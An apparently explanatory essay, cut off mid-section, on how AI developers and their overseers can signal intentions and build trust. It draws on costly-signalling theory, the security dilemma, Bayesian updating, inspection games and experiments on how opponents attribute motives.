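# Signals, verification and trust between AI developers and their overseers

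## Why good intentions are hard to show

Companies that build advanced AI and the bodies that check them both make promises about how they will do their work, but neither can see whether the other means it. A company may announce that it will hold back any model above a certain level of danger until it has safeguards ready. A testing institute may promise to use the company's secrets only for the test. Economists and scholars of international relations have studied this problem for decades, mostly among job applicants and rival states, and much of the vocabulary that people now apply to AI comes from their work.

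The developers are the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the companies that make the chips those models run on, chiefly Nvidia. Their overseers are more varied. Regulators such as the European Commission can fine developers, and government customers such as the US Department of Defense set the terms of contracts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government, and private assessors do similar work at a developer's invitation. One government can hold several of these roles at once. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites military awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

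An overseer fears that a developer will pass the test and then do as it likes, or hide its most dangerous system from the tester. Some suspicion is reasonable whoever runs the company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in an October 2023 brief that private firms' incentives may diverge from those of the state they are based in. A developer fears that a tester with enough access to do the job may also be able to copy trade secrets, and that a government that learns what a model can do may demand a use the developer refuses to allow. Both could relax if each knew the other was what game theorists call benign, meaning that it prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. But a hostile party, which prefers to exploit the other, would give the same assurances as a benign one.

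### Cheap talk and costly signals

A signal is any statement or act from which someone else draws conclusions about the sender's intentions. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) counts an AI company's press releases, its consent to audits and what it leaves unsaid as signals. The company cannot choose which of these signals other people use to judge its intentions.

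Cheap talk is a signal that takes no effort or sacrifice to send, whether it is true or false. It can still convey the truth when the sender and receiver share an interest. Rosenstock describes a game in which one player sees how a coin lands and the other must work it out from a message. If both want the answer to be right, even players with no common language will eventually settle on one. But a player who wins whenever the other guesses heads will report heads every time, and a developer that wants permission to release a model is in much the same position. Rosenstock therefore holds that a statement of ethical commitment cannot by itself signal ethical intent; such statements have to fit robustly with how the companies that make them behave. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to destroy them. They class private diplomatic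 assurances as cheap talk but think that officials who stress the same aims over a long period do shift beliefs a little.

A costly signal requires a sacrifice that a benign sender would make more readily than a hostile one. A large sacrifice is not enough by itself. Suppose being believed is worth B to a benign sender and H to a hostile one, and sending the signal means giving up something worth C to either of them. The signal separates the two only if B > C > H, because then only the benign sender gains by sending it. If both would send it, the signal doesn't help the overseer tell them apart.

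In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), the political scientist Kai Quek sorts costly signals into four kinds, according to whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterward.

**Tying hands** means making a promise that brings a penalty only if it is broken. A developer ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing every new model before release, because customers, staff and the press can then hold a lapse against it. The method needs an audience that is willing and able to punish. Patell and Guest doubt that a state with an overwhelming lead in AI would face such an audience, because its voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary and other states may no longer be able to retaliate.

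**Sunk costs** cannot be recovered, whatever the sender does next. CSET's examples include large investments in facilities for testing AI. The inequality above is hard to satisfy with these costs because C is the same for everyone. Patell and Guest argue that a hostile state on its way to dominance has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one, since it plans to exploit that trust. H is then larger than B, so no value of C satisfies the inequality. Developers and overseers usually disagree over smaller stakes, but the argument applies wherever trust is worth most to the party that would abuse it.

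**Instalment costs** fall due over time, again regardless of conduct. A developer takes on such costs when it agrees to continuing checks on its systems or to ongoing reports on how it uses the AI chips in its data centres. Quek notes that the sender may stop paying, which is impossible with sunk costs, so an instalment plan may need a public promise behind it. But an overseer who expects a report every month will notice when one fails to arrive.

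**Reducible costs** are paid upfront, and the sender recovers some or all of the money if it keeps its word. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow. A developer could similarly deposit a large sum with a third party and get it back once outside tests confirmed that it had kept to its safety limit. A benign developer expects to lose only the use of the money for a while, whereas a hostile one expects to lose the money itself. This difference makes the deposit a useful signal, provided that the sum exceeds what a breach would earn and that somebody can detect the breach. Patell and Guest concede that the required sum could be enormous in the case they study, and that governments have almost no experience with such arrangements.

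Quek also tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that an unnamed country had backed a threat of war over territory with a signal that cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. For sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, only a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0. Reducible costs raised credibility even at 2. The participants were members of the public judging threats by an invented country, so the result is at most a hint that small sacrifices would mostly fail to make a safety pledge more credible to an official.

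Real acts tend to combine several kinds of signal. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a technical and safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced for broad release and gave access to selected technology partners instead. The sales it gave up are a sunk cost, each further month of restraint would be an instalment, and the publicity makes a careless release later more embarrassing. A sceptic can read the same announcement as an advertisement for the model's power. Outsiders also cannot easily estimate the cost to the company, since they do not know what a general release would have earned or what liabilities it would have brought.

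Even a well-designed signal can become less reliable over time. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift" problem, in which a penalty that looks heavy today becomes trivial once the sender has grown much stronger, and a "type shift" problem, in which the sender's character changes, though standard models assume it is fixed. Companies replace their boards and elections replace governments, so developers have as much reason to wonder about the next administration as overseers do about the next chief executive.

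### The security dilemma and the spiral

Mistrust between two parties also tends to reinforce itself. In a security dilemma, the steps one party takes to protect itself make another less safe. The political scientist John Herz, who coined the term in 1950, argued that groups with no common protector gather power to be secure, which frightens their neighbours into gathering more, which in turn frightens the first groups. The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed a similar idea at about the same time but emphasised psychology. Robert Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, quotes Butterfield's description of two fearful parties, in which you feel your own fear vividly but "you cannot enter into the other man's counter-fear". You know that you mean no harm, and you forget that he cannot see inside your mind. Butterfield thought that statesmen could not overcome this, as *To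 Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008) recounts.

In a hypothetical case, a testing institute worried about hidden dangers asks a developer for deeper access. The developer, worried about its secrets, shares less and sends the next request to its lawyers. The institute concludes that the developer is hiding something and asks the legislature for powers to compel it, which confirms the developer's view that the institute never wanted to cooperate. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera uses "spiral" for any conflict that reinforces itself. In this type, which grows out of the security dilemma, each side acts defensively, and the other reads the act as hostile and responds in kind.

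Jervis explained why neither side notices. His twelfth hypothesis is that actors who do not try to hide their intentions assume that others see those intentions accurately. They rarely suspect that the other side is reacting to a much worse impression of them. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) gives the example of the Korean War. As American troops advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed the attack to unremitting hostility because they still believed China had had no cause for alarm.

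A policy that looks prudent can rest on the same assumption. Jervis cites Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, who argued that Americans in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up their arms. If the Soviets were aggressive, the country would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted some money. Perle left out the possibility that the weapons would frighten a peaceful Soviet Union. An overseer who thinks more inspection can at worst waste a developer's time overlooks the same kind of risk, as does a developer who thinks more secrecy can at worst annoy a regulator.

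### When the other side really is hostile

In the spiral model the two parties could have got along, but in the rival deterrence model one of them means harm. Jervis calls them the World War I and World War II models, while warning that neither fits its war very well. In the deterrence model, an aggressor attacks because it underrates the other side's will to resist, and it takes offers of compromise as proof of weakness, so reassurance invites exploitation. A patient overseer gives a hostile developer time to finish what it is hiding, and a developer that opens its files to a hostile overseer gives it the means to attack. The practical difficulty, according to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, is that often either carrots or sticks will work while the other makes things worse.

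Butterfield faced this objection as early as 1951, when a reviewer of his book in The Spectator complained that he carried Christian charity almost to excess, since the power of bad men is never negligible. Jervis, often read as a theorist of misunderstanding, accepts much of it. Rising hostility does not prove that a spiral caused it. The United States and Japan exchanged ever harsher threats and measures through the 1930s, but in his view these mostly revealed an existing conflict, in which Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China and the United States would rather fight than let Japan have it. A developer and a regulator may likewise understand each other perfectly well and still clash because one wants to sell a product that the other wants off the market.

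The two schools therefore disagree largely, as Jervis says, about what a particular opponent wants. He thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Yet he does not conclude that they should correct for the bias, because one error may do more harm than the other. Suppose that trusting a hostile developer would do twenty times the damage of a needless quarrel with a benign one. An overseer should then expect less damage from suspicion than from trust once the chance of hostility exceeds 1 in 21, just under 5 per cent. The developer can reason the same way about the overseer, so two sensible parties may end up in a quarrel that neither wanted. Jervis recommends policies that would not fail disastrously if the guess about the other side were wrong. In practice this means combining firmness with reassurance, though he admits that nobody has fully worked out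 how.

*Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato, 2026) takes a bleaker view, finding that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably drives them to compete. This applies only partly to AI companies, because a developer, unlike a great power, has courts above it and can usually sue to enforce a contract or protect a secret. That helps less when the overseer is the developer's own government, and very little when the dispute is between the United States and China.

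### Capability, conduct and intention

When words and sacrifices leave too much doubt, a party can ask to inspect the other side directly. It can observe what the other side is able to do and what it has done, but not what it intends. An assessor can count chips or test whether a model writes working malicious code. Records can show whether a developer ran the tests it promised, or whether an institute passed a file to another agency.

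Such observation is never complete. Patell and Guest point out that a country trying to prove it had no threatening AI system would have to show that its known systems were harmless and that no unknown ones existed. Showing the second might require outsiders to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country. A clean result on a known model also doesn't stay reliable for long, because anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply remove much of its safety training. All of this becomes harder the more a developer wants to keep secret about its methods.

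Jervis defines a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies. He adds that the state itself may not know them, so an inspector may have nothing definite to find. Nobody can test an AI company's intentions by putting it in the same situation over and over, as testers can with a model. They can do this a thousand times and count how often the model refuses a dangerous request, which is why Patell and Guest can speak of verifying an AI system's propensities as well as its capabilities, although the methods are immature.

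Jervis observes that a state's intentions may remain impossible to determine even after the fact, with all the relevant records open, and that scholars still cannot be sure whether Britain judged Germany's aims correctly before 1914. He also considers what would happen if one side could listen in on the other's deliberations. One historian thought that the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the most anti-Russian member of Disraeli's cabinet. But if the tsar had known that the British could read his telegrams, he could have written them to reassure the British, and they would no longer have been evidence of his intentions.

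Observers have to infer intention from capability and conduct, and the inference is easy to get wrong. Before the German invasion of Norway in 1940, the British and the Norwegians detected German ships heading north. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic, and they took the course as confirmation. But as Jervis points out, ships bound for Norway would have followed the same course at first, so the sightings fit both plans until the routes diverged. Similarly, when no competitor is close and no large customer is pressing a developer to abandon its safety limit, a benign company and a hostile one would both keep the limit, so observers cannot yet tell them apart.

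## How far a signal or an inspection should change a belief

Most observations fit a benign plan a little better than a hostile one, or a little worse. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, gives the size of the change in belief that they justify. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a developer is benign are the chance that it is benign divided by the chance that it is hostile, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 and a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The rule is then:

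new odds = old odds × (chance that a benign developer would do this ÷ chance that a hostile one would)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose an overseer gives a developer a 0.5 chance of being benign, and the developer pledges to test every model before release. If 95 per cent of benign developers and 90 per cent of hostile ones would make that pledge, the ratio is about 1.06 and the overseer's probability rises to 0.51. Suppose instead that the developer holds back a profitable model for three months to finish its tests, which 80 per cent of benign developers and 20 per cent of hostile ones would do. The ratio is now 4, and the probability rises to 0.80.

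Refusing to make the pledge would be stronger evidence than making it. Five per cent of benign developers would refuse, against 10 per cent of hostile ones, so a refusal would halve the odds that the developer is benign, lowering the probability from 0.5 to 0.33.

The ratio depends on which type finds the act worth its price. The condition given earlier, B > C > H, put the same price C on the signal for both types and let them differ in what they would gain by being believed. The economist Michael Spence, who worked out the theory for job applicants in 1973, let the price differ instead. Employers pay the same wage to anyone with a given degree, but the degree costs an able student less effort. Both are cases of a more general condition. If the signal costs a benign developer C₁ and a hostile one C₂, it separates them when

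B > C₁ and H < C₂

so that the value of being trusted covers the benign type's cost but not the hostile type's. Say that trust is worth 10 to either type. Opening its training records costs a benign developer 4 in staff time, and costs a hostile one 15 because it must also give up the project it was hiding. Only the benign developer opens its records, and a single act of this kind would settle the matter. In practice some hostile developers have little to hide and some benign ones can't spare the staff, which is why even a well-chosen signal may have a ratio nearer 4 than infinity.

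### How much trust cooperation needs

Whether a probability of 0.80 is high enough to act on depends on the stakes. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) studies how states that mistrust each other might come to cooperate, and its game fits a developer and an overseer well. The developer cooperates by opening its test records, and the overseer cooperates by using them only for the test. The developer can cheat by leaving out the worst results, and the overseer can cheat by passing secrets to another agency.

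Let R be a party's payoff when both cooperate, T its payoff when it exploits a cooperative partner, P its payoff when neither cooperates, and S its payoff when it cooperates and the other exploits it. A benign party ranks R above T. A hostile one ranks T above R, so in a single round it does better by refusing whatever the other does. Trust, written t, is the probability that the other party is benign. If a benign partner would cooperate, then cooperating yields tR + (1 − t)S on average and refusing yields tT + (1 − t)P. Cooperation is the better choice when

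t ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

P − S is the damage from being exploited, and R − T is what a benign party gains by returning cooperation rather than abusing it. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −2, the threshold is 3/(1 + 3), or 0.75. Two benign parties whose trust in each other is 0.6 will both refuse, because each has an expected payoff of 1.6 from cooperating and 2.2 from refusing. Each then gets 1 instead of the 4 they would have had if both had cooperated. A signal four times as likely to come from a benign party as from one that is not would raise the odds from 1.5 to 6 and trust to 0.86, which is above the threshold.

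One such signal is not enough, because cooperation requires trust on both sides, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) show in their analysis of the same game, *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*. If the developer's delay wins the overseer's trust but the developer's trust in the overseer stays at 0.6, the developer will refuse to cooperate, and the overseer, foreseeing this, will refuse too. Even if both sides' trust exceeds the threshold, both may still refuse, because neither gains by cooperating alone.

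Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that the parties can do better by moving in turn. Suppose the developer goes first and a benign overseer responds in kind, but misreads a cooperative act as hostile with probability π. If the developer refuses, it gets P for certain, because the overseer will refuse as well. It therefore cooperates when

t ≥ (P − S) / ((1 − π)(R − S))

If the overseer misreads one cooperative act in ten, the trust a developer needs to cooperate is 0.56 when it moves first, compared with 0.75 when both sides move at once. A developer whose trust is 0.6 would therefore cooperate if it moved first but refuse if both sides moved at once. If the overseer misreads more than one cooperative act in six, the same developer would refuse in both cases.

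Kydd's remedy for low trust is to add an earlier round to the game, with different stakes, in which a party can send a costly signal. In his central result, reassurance works if trustworthy parties will take more risk for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain why we should expect this difference in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Both types suffer equally from being exploited, but only the hostile type also loses something by passing up a chance to exploit.

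We can use the payoffs above to choose the stakes. Suppose the first round has a fraction α of the second round's stakes, a hostile party gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 4 from exploitation, and trust is 0.3 on both sides. A benign party that cooperates in the first round gives up 1.8α on average for a 0.3 chance of finding a benign partner and gaining 3 in the second round. That chance is worth 0.9, so it cooperates as long as α is no more than 0.5. A hostile party that imitates it gives up 2.4α for a chance, also worth 0.9, to exploit a partner it has fooled, so imitation is not worthwhile once α exceeds 0.375. A first project with between 37.5 and 50 per cent of the later stakes therefore separates the two types.

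At a trust of 0.6, the same calculation gives a range of 1 to 3, so the trial must be at least as important as what follows. This is because a hostile party is more likely to meet a benign partner worth fooling when trust is higher. An overseer that starts with a small pilot project because relations are fairly good may learn very little from it.

Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. The software assigned each player a benign or hostile set of payoffs, told them the chance (one third, one half or two thirds) that their partner was benign, and varied the first-round stakes from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round. As the theory predicts, cooperation became better evidence that a player was benign as it became riskier. Benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest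 stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been in the middle of the range.

But the students cooperated far less than the theory predicted. Under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every benign pair should have cooperated in the second round. When initial trust was one third, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to do so even with middling stakes. Kydd had argued that benign parties could always find a way to reassure each other, however low their trust. Students playing for a dollar or two are weak evidence about regulators, though regulators lack the students' advantage of being told the exact payoffs and the exact chance that a partner is hostile.

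### The spiral as an error in a likelihood

A single wrong number can turn distrust into a spiral. Suppose an overseer's trust in a developer is 0.6, and the developer refuses to hand over a model's weights for testing, citing the risk of theft. Suppose 60 per cent of benign developers and 90 per cent of hostile ones would refuse. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.9, so the odds that the developer is benign fall from 1.5 to 1, and trust falls to 0.50.

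That fall is justified. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that a military build-up should make a rational observer more fearful, even one with no psychological bias. But if the overseer can't imagine why an honest company would refuse, and puts the chance of it doing so at 10 per cent, the ratio becomes 1/9 and trust falls too far, to 0.14. The overseer has observed the refusal accurately and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but has underestimated how frightened a benign developer would be.

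The mistake makes trust much harder to restore. To reach the threshold of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, a developer trusted at 0.50 must send a signal that a benign company is three times as likely to send as one that is not benign. A developer trusted at 0.14 needs a signal for which that ratio is eighteen, and few acts are such clear evidence. After a second refusal, the correct figure is 0.40, but an overseer that repeats its error arrives at about 0.02. Both figures are calculated as if the second refusal were independent evidence. If both refusals follow from one company policy, the second should hardly change the overseer's belief.

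A party can also mistake one act for another. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an overseer sometimes receives a hostile-looking report of a cooperative act, while a hostile act always looks hostile. If the overseer expects every benign developer to cooperate, a hostile-looking report multiplies the odds that the developer is benign by π, the rate at which cooperative acts are misread as hostile. An overseer that thinks this happens one time in a hundred will cut the odds to a hundredth of what they were. The more the overseer trusts its sources, the more a mistaken report lowers these odds.

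The effect of a misreading depends on whether the developer learns of it. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, two benign parties eventually recognise each other and settle into cooperation when each knows how the other read its actions. If those readings are private, the developer believes it has cooperated and sees the overseer's uncooperative response as unprovoked. One error can then start a long conflict, and under some conditions a permanent one.

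Kydd concluded that tragic spirals between well-meaning states probably make up a small share of observed conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that over repeated rounds such conflicts can remain fairly likely even as the rate of misreading approaches zero. But the players in their model care only about the current round, and a patient overseer might accept a loss now to find out whether it had misjudged the developer. To guard against misreading with less loss, each side could state how it read the other's last move.

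### The inspection game

An overseer that is unsure of its judgment of a developer can inspect the developer. In an inspection game, the developer chooses whether to break a rule and the overseer chooses whether to inspect, each without knowing the other's choice. Suppose the developer gains g = 10 by skipping a required safety test. An inspection costs the overseer k = 2 and detects a violation with probability d = 0.8. If the overseer detects a violation, the developer loses its gain and pays a fine of f = 40, and the overseer prevents harm that it values at h = 25. The average payoffs, with the developer's first, are as follows.

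| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer breaks the rule | −30, −7 | 10, −25 |
| Developer keeps the rule | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the overseer always inspects, the developer complies and the inspections are wasted, but if the overseer stops inspecting, the developer breaks the rule. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

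Let p be the rate of inspection. Breaking the rule earns the developer g when it escapes detection and costs it f when it does not, for an average of g − pd(g + f). Keeping the rule earns zero. The two are equal when

p = g / (d(g + f)) = 10 / (0.8 × 50) = 0.25

Now let v be the rate of violation. An inspection averts vdh in harm on average and costs k, so the overseer is indifferent when

v = k / (dh) = 2 / (0.8 × 25) = 0.10

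The fine appears only in the first formula. If the legislature doubles it to 80, the overseer needs to inspect only 14 per cent of the time instead of 25, and the developer still breaks the rule 10 per cent of the time. A bigger fine would at first make the developer more careful, but inspections would then be less worthwhile, and the overseer would cut them until the violation rate returned to 10 per cent. Making inspections cheaper does reduce violations, and if k falls to 1, v falls to 0.05.

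Tsebelis (1990) drew this conclusion about crime and the police, arguing that under a wide variety of conditions heavier penalties don't affect criminal behaviour at equilibrium. Fines still matter, because with these numbers the equilibrium exists only if the fine is above 2.5. Below that level, the developer would be better off breaking the rule even if the overseer inspected every time.

A working paper on tax evasion, *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the payoffs are not independent. That could matter for AI. If the overseer keeps the fine, or gains equal prestige from a successful case, each detection is worth h + f to it. The violation rate then falls from 0.10 to about 0.04, and a fine of 80 lowers it to 0.02.

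The other solution is for the overseer to announce an inspection strategy and commit to it, which *Inspection games*, a survey of the field by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), calls leadership. If the overseer commits to inspecting 26 per cent of the time, the developer loses 0.4 on average by breaking the rule, so it always complies. The overseer loses 0.52 per period to inspections, compared with an average loss of 2.5 in the equilibrium without commitment. With commitment, a larger fine also helps, because it lets the overseer deter the developer with fewer inspections.

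The commitment is hard to keep. Once the developer complies, every inspection comes back clean, and an agency short of money will want to skip the next one. A statute that requires inspections is therefore more convincing than a regulator's announcement that it plans them. The overseer must also avoid running out of inspections. In a version where the inspector has a limited number of visits, von Stengel finds that commitment can induce legal behaviour only while inspections remain.

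A developer that complies under these conditions reveals little about its character. A hostile company facing a 26 per cent inspection rate would comply too, so the likelihood ratio of good behaviour is close to 1. The inspections secure safe conduct, but they don't show the overseer whether the developer would behave the same way unwatched.

### False alarms

So far, the assumption has been that inspections miss some violations but never raise false alarms. Real tests make both errors. Suppose the violation rate is still 10 per cent, but an inspection also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of cases where the developer has kept the rule. In 1,000 inspections, the overseer will detect 80 of the 100 violations and raise 45 false alarms in the 900 cases of compliance. Of the 125 alarms, 36 per cent are false.

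An overseer that treats every alarm as proof would thus be wrong about more than a third of them. A second alarm from an independent test raises the probability of a violation from 64 per cent to 97 per cent, but rerunning the same test might only repeat the mistake. A clean result is more dependable here, since it lowers the probability of a violation from 10 per cent to just over 2 per cent.

False alarms make up a larger share of alarms as violations become rarer. At a violation rate of 1 per cent, they account for 86 per cent. If a committed overseer deters every violation, all the alarms are false, and an agency that judged its success by the number of alarms might conclude that deterrence had failed.

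A fine on every alarm also weakens the incentive to comply, because honest developers sometimes pay it. If a is the false-alarm rate, the inspection rate that keeps the developer indifferent becomes g/(d(g + f) − af), which is about 0.26 instead of 0.25. The effect is small here but grows with a. A benign developer fined 40 for something it did not do also has evidence that the overseer is careless or hostile, and may trust it less in the next dispute. The textbook chapter *Inspector Leadership* (2009) observes that avoiding false alarms is clearly in both players' interest. The two sides can therefore work together on avoiding them even when they agree on little else.

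### Models in which trust evolves

The analysis above assumes that the developer and overseer calculate perfectly. Evolutionary game theory drops that assumption and models populations whose members copy strategies that have worked well for others. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) applies this method to the puzzle about fines. It claims that the puzzle disappears in finite populations.

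In *Trust or Check?*, a study of AI developers and their users, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as reduced monitoring, so trusting a developer means checking its product less often. The definition is practical because outsiders can count checks but can't observe beliefs. It also applies to an overseer that moves a developer from monthly to yearly inspections.

In one model, a user and a developer meet for a number of rounds. The developer earns b from each adoption and pays c if it builds safely or a penalty v if it builds unsafely. Users pay ε for each check. Some users always adopt the product, some never do, and some check every round and stop adopting after an unsafe round. Others start by checking every round but check less often after a run of safe rounds, and a fifth group checks less often once it has lost faith in the developer.

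Bashir and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 0.5 and ten rounds, with relaxed users checking a quarter of the time after three safe rounds. With a penalty of 0.1, a developer facing users who never check earns 3.9 per round from an unsafe product and 3.5 from a safe one. If users check and leave, the developer sells the unsafe product only once and earns 0.39 per round, so losing customers costs it far more than the penalty does. Trust also saves users money, since a relaxed user makes fewer than five checks on average in ten rounds with a safe developer.

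The populations settle into one of three long-run states: unsafe products that nobody adopts, unsafe products that nearly everybody adopts, and safe products in wide use. Which one they reach depends heavily on the cost of checking, ε. In simulations with the penalty at 0.1, a fifth of the cost of safety, developers quickly became safe when ε was low. At ε = 0.5 the populations cycled. Users saw safe products and stopped checking, developers exploited them, and users started checking again. At ε = 1 most users at first adopted without checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

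In the model of Bashir and colleagues, a penalty larger than the cost of safety makes safe development stable even when users adopt unconditionally. An unsafe developer pays the penalty whenever somebody adopts its product, and no regulator decides whether an inspection is worth the money. In Tsebelis's inspection game, a regulator does make that decision, which cancels the effect of a larger fine. The result of Bashir and colleagues therefore doesn't contradict Tsebelis, but it applies to an overseer whose enforcement is reliable.

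Information about developers can partly replace government regulation. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models users who can pay for a careful news outlet that identifies unsafe developers with probability q, or follow a free one that guesses. Safe development spreads in some simulations, but not when the careful outlet is too unreliable or when its reports or safety cost too much. A favourable report has a likelihood ratio of q/(1 − q), so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that a developer is safe by 9 if the outlet is right 90 per cent of the time, and leaves them unchanged if the outlet guesses.

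These models leave out some of the hardest cases. A developer in *Trust or Check?* builds safely in every round of a relationship or in none, so it can't behave well until the checks become rare and then cheat. A hostile party tries this strategy in Kydd's two-round game. The careful outlet has no interests of its own, and the overseer in the inspection game never misuses what it finds.

The models also assume that everybody agrees on what counts as safe. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) relaxes this assumption with an allegory about a village that chooses between an AI that seeks approval and one that audits its own actions for harm. The self-auditing AI can still leave the village worse off if its audit weighs harms differently than the villagers do, and once it dominates, the village cannot easily go back. The model rests on many special assumptions, but the basic point holds without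 them: a developer can pass every inspection and still be following a badly chosen rule.

Another weakness is that no one has a sample of benign and hostile AI developers to show how many of each would refuse to share their weights. The figures of 60 and 90 per cent used above are illustrations, and two fair-minded observers could choose different ones. They would at least know where they disagreed, and could argue about what a benign company has to fear from sharing its weights instead of whether this company is benign.

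The inspection game also omits any loss to the developer from being inspected. Suppose each inspection exposes the developer's secrets to a rival, a loss of 20. At an inspection rate of 0.25, a developer that keeps every rule loses 5 per period on average, half of what it could gain by breaking one. The loss is the same whether or not the developer complies, so it does not affect the decision to break a rule, but it does affect whether a developer with a choice will let inspectors in.

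## Experiments on how opponents judge each other's motives

An overseer that uses Bayes' rule has to estimate how often a benign developer would refuse a request, and that estimate comes from its own beliefs about developers. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people form such beliefs about opponents, mostly among voters and citizens of countries in conflict. No one appears to have published a study of what the staff of AI companies and their regulators think motivates each other, so the evidence comes from other disputes, some of them far more bitter.

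### Love and hate as explanations

People in a conflict tend to think that their own side is motivated by care for its members and the other side by hatred. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) named this tendency in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* and measured it in five studies.

In the simplest experiment, 285 American Democrats and Republicans recruited online each judged either their own party or the other, assigned at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how far that party's conduct in political conflict came from "love" (empathy, compassion and kindness towards its own members) and from "hate" (dislike, indifference and hatred towards its opponents). Participants gave their own party 4.47 for love and 3.63 for hate, and gave the other party nearly the reverse, 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hate.

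Waytz and colleagues then studied the question in a violent conflict. They interviewed 497 Israelis by telephone and 1,266 Palestinians face to face, and asked why many Israelis supported the bombing of Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. Respondents rated possible reasons from 1 (certainly not for this reason) to 4 (certainly for this reason).

| Whose support for violence | Who judged it | Love of own side | Hatred of the other |
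|---|---|---|---|
| Israelis' | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis' | Palestinians | 2.77 | 3.45 |
| Palestinians' | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians' | Israelis | 2.23 | 3.27 |

Each side rated the other as motivated more by hatred than by love. Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27, almost the same as Palestinians' own rating, but they rated Palestinian love more than a point lower than Palestinians did. Palestinians' ratings of Israelis differed from Israelis' self-ratings mainly on hatred, which Palestinians put at 3.45 and Israelis at 2.30.

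An observer who correctly sees the other side as hostile can still misunderstand it by overlooking what it is trying to protect. For example, a company that fights a disclosure rule may well resent the regulator and also worry about its customers' data.

These experiments don't prove who was right. People may flatter themselves, but Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in how people respond, not an error. Hatred can also be real. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) let football fans and supporters of political parties keep some money, use it to help their own group, or use it at the rival group's expense. Hatred of the other group could play an important part, depending on how much enmity there was, whether the conflict was about morality, and what form the harm took. People were more willing to withhold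 a benefit from rivals than to hurt them actively. Arguments about AI are often moral, so an overseer or developer who suspects ill will may be right.

It is less clear how much the asymmetry matters. In a further sample of 498 Israelis, those who saw more hate than love behind Palestinian violence were less willing to negotiate. The correlation was −0.23, so how people explained the violence accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their willingness. The correlation with willingness to vote for a peace deal was weaker still (−0.15). The survey cannot show which came first, since people who have given up on negotiation may decide afterwards that the other side is hateful.

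In the American samples, Waytz and colleagues found no sign that the pattern differed between Democrats and Republicans. The test was weak because only 19 per cent of the first sample, or about 54 people, were Republicans.

Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, repeated the American study on larger and somewhat better balanced samples, of 635 people in 2018 and 641 in 2019. The asymmetry appeared both times, at least as strongly as in the original, and again when 500 of the second group returned three months later. Hughes and Stewart also measured how threatening each person found the other party, using 24 questions about its power and values. They then scored the motives attributed to each party by subtracting its hate score from its love score. Among people judging the other party, a sense of threat one standard deviation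 higher was associated with a score 1.17 points lower in the first study and 0.92 lower in the second. Among people judging their own party, threat made no detectable difference.

This fits the security dilemma described earlier. Frightened people thought worse of the opponent but no better of themselves. But Hughes and Stewart measured fear rather than inducing it, so they can't rule out that a low opinion of the opponent's motives causes the fear. They also did not preregister the studies, that is, publicly fix their analysis in advance.

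### Paying people to be accurate

If the asymmetry arises partly because people don't try hard to judge accurately, paying them for accuracy should reduce it. Waytz and colleagues tested this on 331 Democrats and Republicans. They told all participants that their ratings of the other party would be compared with that party's own answers, and told a randomly chosen group that they could earn $12 for an accurate judgment.

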